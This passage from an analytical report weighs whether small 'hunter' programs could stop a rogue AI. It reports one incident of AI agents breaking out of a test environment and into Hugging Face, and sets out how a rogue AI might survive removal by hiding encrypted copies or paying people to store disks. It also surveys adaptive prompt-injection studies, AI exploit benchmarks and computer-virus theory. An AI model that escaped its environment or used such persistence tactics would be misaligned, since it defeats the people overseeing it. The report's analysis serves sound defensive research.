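Most attackers will not have had months of practice against their target. Google DeepMind's November 2026 study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, shows what happens when they have to work out an attack as they go. Each attacker was a team of 16 agents, all running on the same model, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. They had to make the target take some harmless action unrelated to its task, such as logging a blood-pressure reading while it was booking a tutor. These are the shares of 100 scenarios in which they succeeded within 150 attempts:

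| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 99% |

The weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Argon, the most capable of them. Argon was a much better attacker. It abandoned poor strategies sooner and was better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary part of the target's task. In a separate comparison, attackers running on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 succeeded against Argon in about 3% of scenarios, so the zeros in the table do not mean that only Argon could successfully attack Argon.

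Argon's own attackers had beaten a target running on Argon in 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 34% after the full 320. If every attempt had had the same small chance of success, the second figure would have been about 26%. The difference suggests that the attackers were learning, though with only 100 scenarios some of it could be luck.

The results for GLM-5.3 support the opposite view, that an attacker can be less capable than its target. On ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 scores 54.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 22.3%, yet Flash fooled GLM-5.3 in 93 of 100 scenarios. A model can evidently be good at breaking into software and very bad at ignoring instructions from strangers. If a rogue AI were built on such a model, a less capable attacker might still succeed against it.

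Smaller studies also suggest that the target's safeguards can matter more than the attacker's skill. In *ACEA* (2026), a contest between attacking and defending models, the same pairing of attacker and defence produced no successful attacks against one target model and 21 in 30 rounds against another. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could persuade others to write one-sided essays against the scientific consensus. On the two topics where the targets' safeguards were strongest, replacing a small attacker with one about 100 times larger from the same family made no difference.

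These tests all measure whether a model will do one thing it should not do, but none measures whether an attacker can make a model shut itself down permanently. A rogue AI that cares about staying in operation might be suspicious of a request to shut down permanently, although an attacker could try to trick it into a harmless-looking action with the same result.

### Small models and an old flaw

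An AI with well-defended judgement may still run on a machine that isn't well defended. Anthropic's showcase examples for Mythos Preview included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. FreeBSD copied data from the network into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit, a mistake much like the one in the insurer's image program.

Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding flaws, doubted that finding this one required a leading model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes giving the faulty code to eight cheaper models, all of which found the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

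But Fort had shown the models where to look. He gave them just the faulty function, cut out of the operating system, and told them that it handled data arriving from the network. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection. It is a serious objection because most of the work is finding the right function among millions of lines of code.

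The test had another weakness, as a reader pointed out, because a model that labels all code as flawed will also flag every real flaw. Fort therefore showed six models the repaired code, three times each. Only one correctly identified it as safe every time, while three labelled it vulnerable every time. The models also did much worse on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One of eight worked out the whole problem, and another labelled the code "robust".

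Fort answered the main objection with a second test, described in *System Over Model*. A simple program has a cheap model read every file in a project, note anything suspicious and then check its own findings several times. Six models were given the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, and they found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. They wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only 1 of 18 runs, so repeated checking had removed most of the false alarms.

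He then ran the program on all 35,000 files in the core of FreeBSD, using GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model OpenAI offered. The run took ten hours and produced hundreds of suspected flaws. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of other AI tools and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. All the computing for both operating systems and the model comparisons cost less than $100.

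This is the 300-tries calculation in practice. A weak model that looks everywhere can find flaws that stronger searchers have missed, because a wrong guess has almost no downside. Fort has a commercial interest in the result, and he concedes that the program would probably miss many of the more complex flaws his company has found. But the confirmed bugs are good evidence that an attacker much less capable than the best models can still find flaws that those models and human experts have overlooked.

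Using a flaw is harder than finding one. Mythos's exploit for the FreeBSD flaw was more than three times as large as the space available, so Mythos delivered it in 15 pieces. None of the cheaper models proposed this solution when Fort described the problem to them. Several suggested other approaches, which he did not test.

### Getting through a defended network

Breaking into one machine is rarely enough, and weak attackers seem to do especially badly in long intrusions. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AI agents on practice networks containing hidden files, called flags, that prove an attacker has reached a particular machine. On a network of 15 machines with no defender, an agent running on a leading model captured 52% of the flags, while one running on a smaller model, alias2-mini, captured 1 of 27. On another set of networks,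 the leading model's agent captured 41% of the flags and alias2-mini's captured none.

The researchers then added AI defenders that could repair machines, watch for intruders and respond to them. The defenders cut the stronger attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, depending on the network. In one military exercise, an attacker that had taken over all 16 machines when unopposed took over none once the defenders were added.

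The small model was a much better defender than attacker. On some networks it protected the flags as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and it finished its first round of repairs sooner. But on a simulated company network, the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as it had taken with no defender present. The small model noticed the intruder ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had, but then it didn't change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of its own systems. A less capable defender could therefore defend well when the job was mostly preparation, but not when it had to react to a stronger opponent.

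A hunter would face the same difficulty from the other side. It could prepare for years before an emergency, partly by finding flaws in common software, which weak models do well. But once it entered a machine, it might face a more capable AI that was changing passwords, closing flaws and moving copies of itself elsewhere.

### An experiment that could settle it

The claim that a weaker attacker can succeed is well supported for attacks on an AI's judgement when the attacker can practise against the target or a series of weaker related models. KataGo's defeat and Yin's tiny attacker are both strong evidence for this. The claim is poorly supported when the attacker has to improvise against a more capable and well-defended model. In attacks on computers, a weak model can find useful flaws, but the evidence so far suggests that it will struggle to carry out a long intrusion, even when nobody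 is trying to stop it.

None of these experiments combines the conditions a hunter would face. Panfilov and colleagues varied the ability of both attackers and targets, but the targets only answered questions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had AI attack and defend a real network, but did not report a test of a weak attacker against a strong defender.

A better test would put a capable agent on a sealed practice network and instruct it to keep at least one copy of itself running. It could repair machines, watch for intruders and move its copies around. Attackers of widely different ability would try to stop every copy within a time limit. Some would first practise for weeks on an identical agent, while others would have no practice against it. To separate the two kinds of attack, some attackers could use only planted text and others only software flaws. The researchers would then retrain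 the target and repeat the attacks, so that the practised attackers faced an agent that had changed since they studied it.

If weak attackers with practice did nearly as well as strong ones, even against the retrained target, that would show that small hunting tools can work. If success still fell steeply as the target became more capable than the attacker, a hunter would have to be about as capable as the AI it was hunting, and would carry the dangers of such a capable AI. A result in between seems most likely, with practice making up for a small gap in capability but not a large one. The usefulness of a small hunting tool would then depend heavily on the size of the gap.

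The experiment would be dangerous because, like research on disabling MAICAs, it needs a target that resists removal. Researchers could start with deliberately weak models on both sides, since the claim concerns the difference in capability between them, but the results might not hold for strong models.

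## What the comparison with biological infection supports

Nobody has tested whether a small tool can stop a much smarter AI, so some writers draw an analogy with biology. A virus has no intelligence, yet it can kill a person. Similarly, a simple program might disable an AI far more intelligent than itself.

Sotos (2021), a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, writes in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that "intellect is not all." He points out that tiny-brained snakes bite five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand of them, and that smallpox, which has no intelligence, helped destroy the Aztec civilisation. He concludes that people should guard dangerous tools, such as the means to engineer microbes, because malicious humans could misuse them long before a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) existed. He does not argue for hunter AI, but he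 adds that a superintelligent AI would not become invulnerable immediately. Its plan to protect itself might require physical things that take time to obtain, and people could stop it in the meantime.

A short forum post, *Nonsuperintelligent AI threat*, imagines a computer virus that is better than people at computer security but has no general intelligence. The post asks how clever such a virus would have to be to do as much damage as a planet-wide electromagnetic pulse. The post is about the danger to people, but someone could aim the same program at an AI.

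In this comparison, a rogue AI is the host when a hunter attacks it, and the hunter is the infection. The AI becomes the infection when it copies itself across the world's computers. Most of what computer scientists have learned about infection concerns this second role, though some applies to both.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

The biological language entered computer science mainly through Fred Cohen's work in 1984, although *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)* (Kopriva, 2024) traces the word "virus" for a malicious program back to about 1970. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of Cohen's work, defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. A program that spreads across a network without infecting other programs is a *worm*.

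Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly sort every program into viruses and non-viruses. If a perfect detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then infects other programs if the detector reports that it is safe and infects nothing if the detector reports a virus. The detector would be wrong in both cases, so a perfect one cannot exist.

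The proof does not rule out imperfect detectors. Cohen observes that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it, and that for any particular detector, some virus can evade it. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) says that "Impossible doesn't mean hopeless." A detector that makes occasional mistakes can still be very useful.

The proof applies to any detector, however capable, including a superintelligence. A rogue AI could not have a test that recognised every hostile program before running it. This gives the biological comparison some mathematical support, but less than it might seem, because the AI could refuse to run anything unfamiliar. Cohen found that isolation was the only provably safe policy. People reject it because they want to share software, but a rogue AI might have less use for other people's programs.

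A misbehaving AI would have to read things to act in the world, and that might be enough to expose it to attack. Cohen argued that there is no basic difference between data and instructions, because what a piece of information does depends on how the machine interprets it. Prompt injection is a modern example.

Cohen also proved that no program can always tell whether two altered versions of a virus are equivalent, so a hunter could not perfectly identify altered copies of its target. It would leave some copies running or delete innocent people's software, depending on how strict its test was.

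### Immune systems for computers

If perfect detection is impossible, a defender can imitate the body, which survives even though its detection is imperfect. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues imitated the way the body produces T cells, a kind of immune cell. The body makes the cells' receptors largely at random, then destroys the cells that react to its own proteins, so the remaining cells react only to things that don't belong.

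Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of human immunity to a computer. For example, suppose a file consists of the strings 1000, 1001 and 0011. The computer generates four random strings: 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. It throws away 1000 and 1001, because the file contains them, and keeps the other two as detectors. If a virus later changes 0011 to 0111, the detector 0111 matches and the computer raises an alarm. The real system used longer strings and accepted partial matches.

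Ten detectors caught a real virus called Timid in all 100 trials on one file. Single-character changes were harder to catch, and 100 detectors missed such a change 24% of the time. Forrest and colleagues proposed giving every site its own random set of detectors. If five sites suffer the same change, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.24^5, or about 0.0008, so at least one site will almost certainly detect it, even if another is compromised.

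The method had serious limits. It needed about 69 random candidates to protect 8 strings and about 35,000 to protect 128, and it suited only files that rarely change.

The idea of giving each site different detectors has survived these problems. Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, list diversity among the features of immune systems that computers should copy. A rogue AI made of identical copies would lack this diversity, so one exploit might work on all of them. This would help the hunter, at least until the AI varies its copies or the software they run on.

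Kephart's *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* describes a more complete system that he designed at IBM. When a monitor detected something unusual that the scanner did not recognise, the system ran *decoys*, programs that existed only to be infected. From the infected decoys it extracted a short sequence of code shared by every copy of the virus, checked that ordinary software did not contain the sequence, and worked out how to repair infected programs. Much of this ran in IBM's laboratory, where one expert working half-time could keep up with new viruses, while some other companies needed a dozen or more experts.

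Kephart also found two places where biology was a poor guide. A body can kill an infected cell because it has plenty of others, but a computer user may have only one copy of a program, so the system should repair an infected program if possible. A body can also safely reject almost anything unfamiliar, but computer owners install new software all the time, and deleting a legitimate program may do more harm than the virus would. Both differences count against a hunter that has to work on other people's machines.

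*Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart, 1995) predicted that "intelligent agents" moving through networks would create favorable conditions for a new kind of virus.

### When an infection dies out

A defender doesn't have to protect every machine to stop an infection from spreading. Kephart uses flu to explain why. An outbreak eventually dies out if each sick person infects 0.9 others on average, but it will probably become an epidemic if each infects 1.1.

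Epidemiologists write R0 for the number of others that one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, that share of the infections fails, and each case infects only R0 × (1 − *p*) others. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below one, which happens when:

*p* > 1 − 1/R0

If each infected computer would infect five others if none were patched, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. With 85% of computers patched, each case leads to 0.75 more, so 100 cases lead to 75, then 56, then 42. With 75% patched, each case leads to 1.25 more, so 100 cases lead to 125, then 156. Near the threshold, a small difference in patching can therefore determine whether the infection dies out or spreads.

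Faster detection also lowers the threshold, because R0 depends on how long a machine stays infected. If an infected computer infects another every two days and its owner takes ten days to clean it, it infects five others, and the threshold is 80%. If better monitoring cuts the ten days to four, it infects only two, and the threshold drops to 50%.

This favors defensive AI, but a rogue AI would break several of the model's assumptions. The model treats contacts as random, so an infected machine wastes most of its attempts on patched ones. An AI could search for unpatched machines and concentrate on those. It could also find a new vulnerability, which would make patched machines susceptible again until they had a fix for it. And an AI might stay on a neglected office computer for years, whereas a flu patient recovers or dies within weeks. Reaching the threshold would slow the AI's spread but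 wouldn't remove existing copies.

### A race between two infections

The hunter has to remove those copies. This is difficult because, as Cohen pointed out in 1984, a cleaned program can catch the virus again while the cleaner is working elsewhere. He wrote that if the cleaner spreads more slowly than the virus, removal will probably fail unless people shut down part of the system.

Suppose a hostile program starts as one copy, doubles every hour, and spreads for ten hours before anyone releases a counter-program. By then it has 2^10, or 1,024, copies. The table shows what happens next if there are enough vulnerable machines for both programs and neither removes the other.

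| Hours after release | Hostile program | Counter-program, same speed | Counter-program, twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

As long as both programs keep doubling at the same rate, the hostile one has about 1,000 times as many copies. A counter-program that doubles every half-hour catches up in ten hours, but by then each has more than a million copies.

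A counter-program might well spread faster than the AI it targets. A worm can be smaller than ten kilobytes, while a capable AI model may take up hundreds of gigabytes. Over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second, sending 400 gigabytes takes about nine hours, while sending a small worm takes less than a thousandth of a second. Unlike a natural virus, the counter-program could also start from many places at once. If governments released it from 1,024 machines simultaneously, they would cancel the head start entirely.

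But suppose there are only about a million vulnerable machines. After ten hours the hostile program holds nearly all of them, and an equally fast counter-program has about 1,000. The counter-program can clear the rest in ten more doublings, but only if the hostile program left open the flaw it used to get in. Starting late therefore matters much less than being unable to enter machines the hostile program already holds.

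### Worms that removed other worms

Programmers have released counter-programs against real worms several times. In the early 1970s, Creeper moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and displayed a message inviting people to catch it. Reaper followed and deleted it. The episode caused little damage, but it was close to a laboratory exercise because programmers at the same company wrote both programs, Creeper did not resist deletion, and the network was tiny.

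In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A week later another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and searched for more machines. It was also programmed to delete itself after a set date. Welchia repaired many computers whose owners had done nothing, but its searches produced enough traffic to clog networks, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy. Its author had nobody's permission and no way to test it on the variety of networks it would enter.

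Kephart had proposed a gentler way to fight one spreading program with another. In his design, a computer that found a virus would send its neighbours a "kill signal" containing the cure. Infected neighbours would remove the virus and pass the signal on. Healthy ones would keep the cure but not pass the signal on, so it would follow the virus and then stop. It would work only on computers that already had the software to receive it, presumably with their owners' consent. IBM had not built this part, and Kephart was still studying how to stop false kill signals, which a malicious user might send.

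The clearest case of malware competing for the same machines began in 2016, between Mirai and Hajime. Mirai took over cameras, routers and other household devices by trying factory-set passwords, and its operators used them to knock websites offline. Hajime got into similar devices in much the same way, but it closed several of the network ports that Mirai used and displayed a message from an author claiming to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. Estimates of Hajime's size ranged from tens of thousands of devices to about 300,000.

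Hajime's protection was temporary. Hajime ran only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it and left the old password in place. Hajime's owner could also have sent new instructions to every device it ran on at any time. Nobody is known to have used Hajime for an attack, but the device owners had to rely on a stranger's good intentions.

Mirai also defended the devices it infected by shutting down rival programs and closing the route it had used to get in. If a crude worm could do that in 2016, anyone building a program to hunt a rogue AI should expect the AI to do it too. When Vermeer considers digital vermin, he has to assume that the AI has not already "inoculated" its machines against them.

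These cases show that a program with no intelligence can remove another program from a great many computers. In these cases, no target noticed the attack and changed its defences.

### What evolution did for the virus

A simple virus can infect a far more complex organism because evolution has adapted it to its hosts. The smallpox virus descended from countless generations of viruses, and the versions that spread badly disappeared. It was new to the Aztecs, but it had been infecting other human beings for centuries. Similarly, the small attacking models in recent experiments practised on close relatives of their targets before they beat stronger models. A hunter aimed at an AI that resembled known models might have the same kind of advantage. It would have less of this advantage against an AI that had rewritten itself, much as a plant virus is poorly adapted to infecting people.

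People also remember the viruses that succeed. Most viruses cannot infect humans, and most mutations make a virus no better at it. Viruses that infect humans can still emerge after many failures, because no particular attempt has to work. A government that releases a hunter needs that particular hunter to stop a particular AI. Supporters of a hunter therefore need a much stronger claim than "some virus can kill some people."

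The successes were also incomplete. Smallpox killed roughly 30% of the people it infected, and by Sotos's figures about 2% of snakebite victims die (100,000 of five million). A disease that kills 30% of its victims is a catastrophe for humanity, but a hunter that removed 30% of a rogue AI's copies would have failed, because the rest could replace them within hours.

An AI spread across many computers is more like a species than a person, and diseases rarely wipe out a species. There are exceptions, such as a fungus carried around the world by trade that has driven dozens of frog species to extinction, most of which had no earlier contact with it. But an AI, unlike a frog, can make backups. *Environments for killing AIs* (2013), an essay in a series on AI design, describes an AI that hides encrypted copies in file-sharing networks and later reassembles itself, much as in Gruetzemacher's scenario.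 It might also pay an unsuspecting person to store disks and run them on a certain date, so even rebooting every computer on Earth from a clean disk might not eliminate it.

Intelligence also helped against smallpox, though slowly. Vaccination eradicated the disease, partly because health workers traced each patient's contacts and immunised them. In 2020, scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic code, but testing and approval took most of the year. People cannot quickly rewrite their own cells, whereas an AI that discovered how a hunter was getting in could write a patch, test it on a copy of itself and install it on the others, perhaps within minutes. It could also make mistakes, and a patch might break its own software. Still, the host's ability to repair itself deliberately is the biggest difference between the two cases, and that ability grows as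 the AI becomes more capable.

### From killing to threatening

The comparison doesn't support the case for deterrence. A virus doesn't threaten its host, and whether it leaves doesn't depend on the host behaving well. It gains nothing from being feared, and when it kills, the death is usually a side effect of its reproduction.

In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) propose features on every device that would let people eradicate one superintelligent AI or all of them. They expect this power to deter such AIs from attacking humanity. They would also let AIs leave backups in a protected "shelter", so that being switched off need not be permanent. People can't make a pathogen a comparable offer. Whether the offer would influence an AI depends on what the AI wants and believes, which we can't infer from how infections work.

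Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's method also differs from infection because it relies on separate security hardware that people would have to install in advance. Wittkotter proposed the same kind of hardware against Hacker-AI. The two accept that an AI could move its code to other machines, but think that with enough preparation people could destroy every hiding place or make it unusable. This is closer to giving the world's computers an immune system than to releasing a virus, and it would need the cooperation of nearly every manufacturer.

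### What a hunter's builders can still take from biology

The comparison does show that high intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI is invulnerable. Cohen's proof rules out a perfect test for hostile programs, however intelligent the AI running it. But showing that an attack is possible is very little help in estimating how likely it is to work.

Biology is more useful as a guide to timing. In the race calculation, a counter-program does best if it is ready before the AI has spread, starts from many machines and reaches the AI before the AI has fixed its own flaws. That would mean building and storing the weapon in advance, which is what critics of attack-capable AI fear. Patching and monitoring also benefit from an early start but don't create a weapon, and the threshold calculation shows that they can work before they reach every machine.

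Suppressing a rogue AI may also be more realistic than eradicating it. *Environments for killing AIs* counts an AI as "killed" once it can no longer threaten anyone, even if some copies survive. By the essay's rough estimate, the world had a million networks large enough to be useful to a rogue AI. If most of these were well monitored, the AI might be limited to scattered home computers while its opponents had far more computing power. A reader objected that the AI would probably get back online. That is a serious risk, so people would have to keep monitoring for as long as any copy might survive.

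## Whether AI now helps attackers or defenders more

Monitoring the world's computers for surviving copies of a rogue AI would be much easier if break-ins were expensive. The *offence-defence balance* is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop it. A rogue AI would be an attacker while it spreads and a defender on machines it already holds, so cheaper break-ins would help it reach new machines but also help whoever is hunting it get into the ones it holds.

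AI has made both attack and defence easier. Attackers have probably gained more so far, but most of the evidence comes from tests and officials' judgement rather than counts of successful attacks.

### Why the same skill can favour either side

An AI that can find the missing size check in the dental insurer's image program is as useful to a thief as to the program's maker. If the maker gets the AI several months before any thief does, the maker can find the flaw and send out a fix before anyone attacks. AI companies try to create this head start. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities of its Astra model to a group of testers first, then to defenders through a scheme called Daybreak Blue.

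The head start is short, since downloadable models trail closed ones by only four to seven months in attack skill. Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws suggests this is too little time. Attackers also don't need much money. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at its 32-step attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made the least progress.

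Even when a fix exists, it has to reach users before attackers work out what it repairs. Suppose 100,000 machines run a faulty program, and every ten days owners patch half of the machines that are still exposed. An attacker who needs 30 days to turn the published patch into an exploit will find 12,500 machines still open. An attacker whose AI does the job in one day will find about 93,300:

- After 30 days: 100,000 × 0.5^(30/10) = 12,500
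- After 1 day: 100,000 × 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 93,300

Owners would have to halve the number of exposed machines every eight hours to get it back down to 12,500 within that day. An AI that writes patches faster doesn't shorten this delay, which comes from installing them.

An AI's mistakes also usually do more harm to a defender than to an attacker. If a criminal's agent crashes the insurer's website, the criminal loses a few dollars and can try another firm. If the insurer's agent wrongly disconnects a server, dentists can't send in their X-rays. An attacker can therefore let an unreliable AI act alone, while a sensible defender often makes it wait for a person's approval. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than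 defenders*).

Attackers who need secrecy have less of this advantage. A spy whose AI agent sets off an alarm may lose months of preparation and show the target what to fix.

### What current models can break into

The most capable models can now take over a fairly well-protected network without human help, at least when nobody is defending it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, failed every time.

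*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are in separate parts of the network, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, but without an account on that network. To succeed, it had to recover a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research computers.

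AISI gave the models this goal without hints and had not planted a route for them to find. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier simulations.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

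These results came only eight months after a model first completed The Last Ones, the easier, 32-step network. That network has about 20 machines in four sections, with flaws that AISI arranged into an attack chain. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones twice as often as the April version and was the first model to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower.

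| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | all completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
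| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |

Zero Energy was still easier than many real targets. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and used software updates from before September 2026. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zorz adds that the network was small and had no real users or cloud services. But AISI thinks a bigger budget, better tools or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

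The most important limitation for judging the offence-defence balance is that nobody responded to alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no human or AI security team. In one of the exercises run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, adding AI defenders stopped the attacker completely. Zero Energy therefore shows how skilled attackers have become, but provides little evidence of how much effort it would take to stop them. The NCSC still took the result seriously. The summary of its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

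Tests of narrower skills show similar progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, did this work with OpenAI.

ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 does substantially better on it than Claude Opus 5. The most detailed results are older and come from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which describes 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. The model has two hours to make the target run unauthorized code,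 and must prove it has done so by retrieving a secret string from a protected location. A second AI then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier way in.

In May 2026, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%), and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. GPT-5.5 did better against the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12. These figures come from tests with standard protections, such as the random placement of programs in memory, switched off. Switching them on cut success substantially but did not eliminate it, so decades of defensive work still have value against AI.

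The paper's cost estimates also allow a rough price per exploit. GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 per task on average, counting failures, so its 120 exploits came to about $260 each:

898 × $34.55 ÷ 120 ≈ $259

The same calculation for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, gives about $420. The newer model cost more per task but succeeded more than twice as often.

OpenAI later said that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, which implies that they had solved the other 700 at least once by July. The 700 combines attempts by all of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether a model had used the intended flaw, so the figures don't show that a single model improved from 120 to 700 in two months.

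### How Hugging Face caught its intruders

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where real defenders were also using AI. The company had a language model filtering out false alarms, and it says it discovered the intrusion when this system connected several warning signs.

By then the agents had taken over several groups of servers and collected passwords, mostly during a weekend. They went from controlling one small part of a server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the first warnings did not reach anyone quickly enough. If a firm's staff ignore alarms from 5 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, an attacker has 64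 hours, enough for four consecutive GPT-6.2 Astra runs of median length on Zero Energy.

The intrusion into Hugging Face itself probably lasted from about Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. OpenAI dates the first theft of passwords from Hugging Face's servers to 11 July, and Hugging Face says in its technical timeline that the agents spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure. The timeline covers a longer period, about four and a half days from 9 to 13 July, probably because it includes preparation elsewhere. On 9 July an agent took over a customer's application at another company, Modal, and the agents later used that application to launch attacks.

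For about another week, nobody knew where the attack had come from. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on Thursday 16 July and said it had been detected "earlier this week", so 13 July at the earliest. The company did not yet know which model the attacker had used. According to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI.

OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords that OpenAI's agents had obtained. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because someone had used them in the attack, and OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had found the activity "internally". That is true of the activity on its own network, but OpenAI needed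 Hugging Face's information to connect that activity to the attack.

Defenders may not be able to use the best AI, as Hugging Face found when commercial models blocked its analysis of the attack. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, which also kept the attack data, and any passwords in it, inside the company. Willison thinks the incident makes a strong case that unequal access to models is harming software security. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards, but it advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready before an attack.

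OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models. Such programmes could remove much of this disadvantage, but only for organisations that join before they need help. GLM-5.2 was probably less capable than the models behind the attack, but it was good enough for the job, presumably because reading a record of an attack is easier than inventing one.

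The defenders did fairly well. They stopped the intrusion, rebuilt the affected servers and found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that millions of people download. But the attackers got some private data and many passwords. Hugging Face also has more security expertise than a non-technical business such as a dental insurer, and a small firm might never have noticed the intrusion.

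### The race to patch PHP

The October 2026 flaws in PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use, tested how quickly fixes can reach users. On 21 October, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would build exploits before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys. Nobody had reported mass attacks on real sites, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

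Defenders seem to have won the first five days, which is encouraging because working exploits existed and the number of possible targets was enormous. But defenders had unusual advantages. Friendly researchers found the flaws first, which gave defenders two months to prepare, and the publicity gave owners a strong reason to patch immediately. A flaw in the insurer's image program would get little publicity. Limiting access to a website also harms its owner, even if nobody attacks it.

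A lack of reported attacks also does not mean that none took place. A spy who used the flaws to enter a few valuable sites would try not to be noticed, and might still have access after the owners installed the patch.

### What attackers are doing with AI

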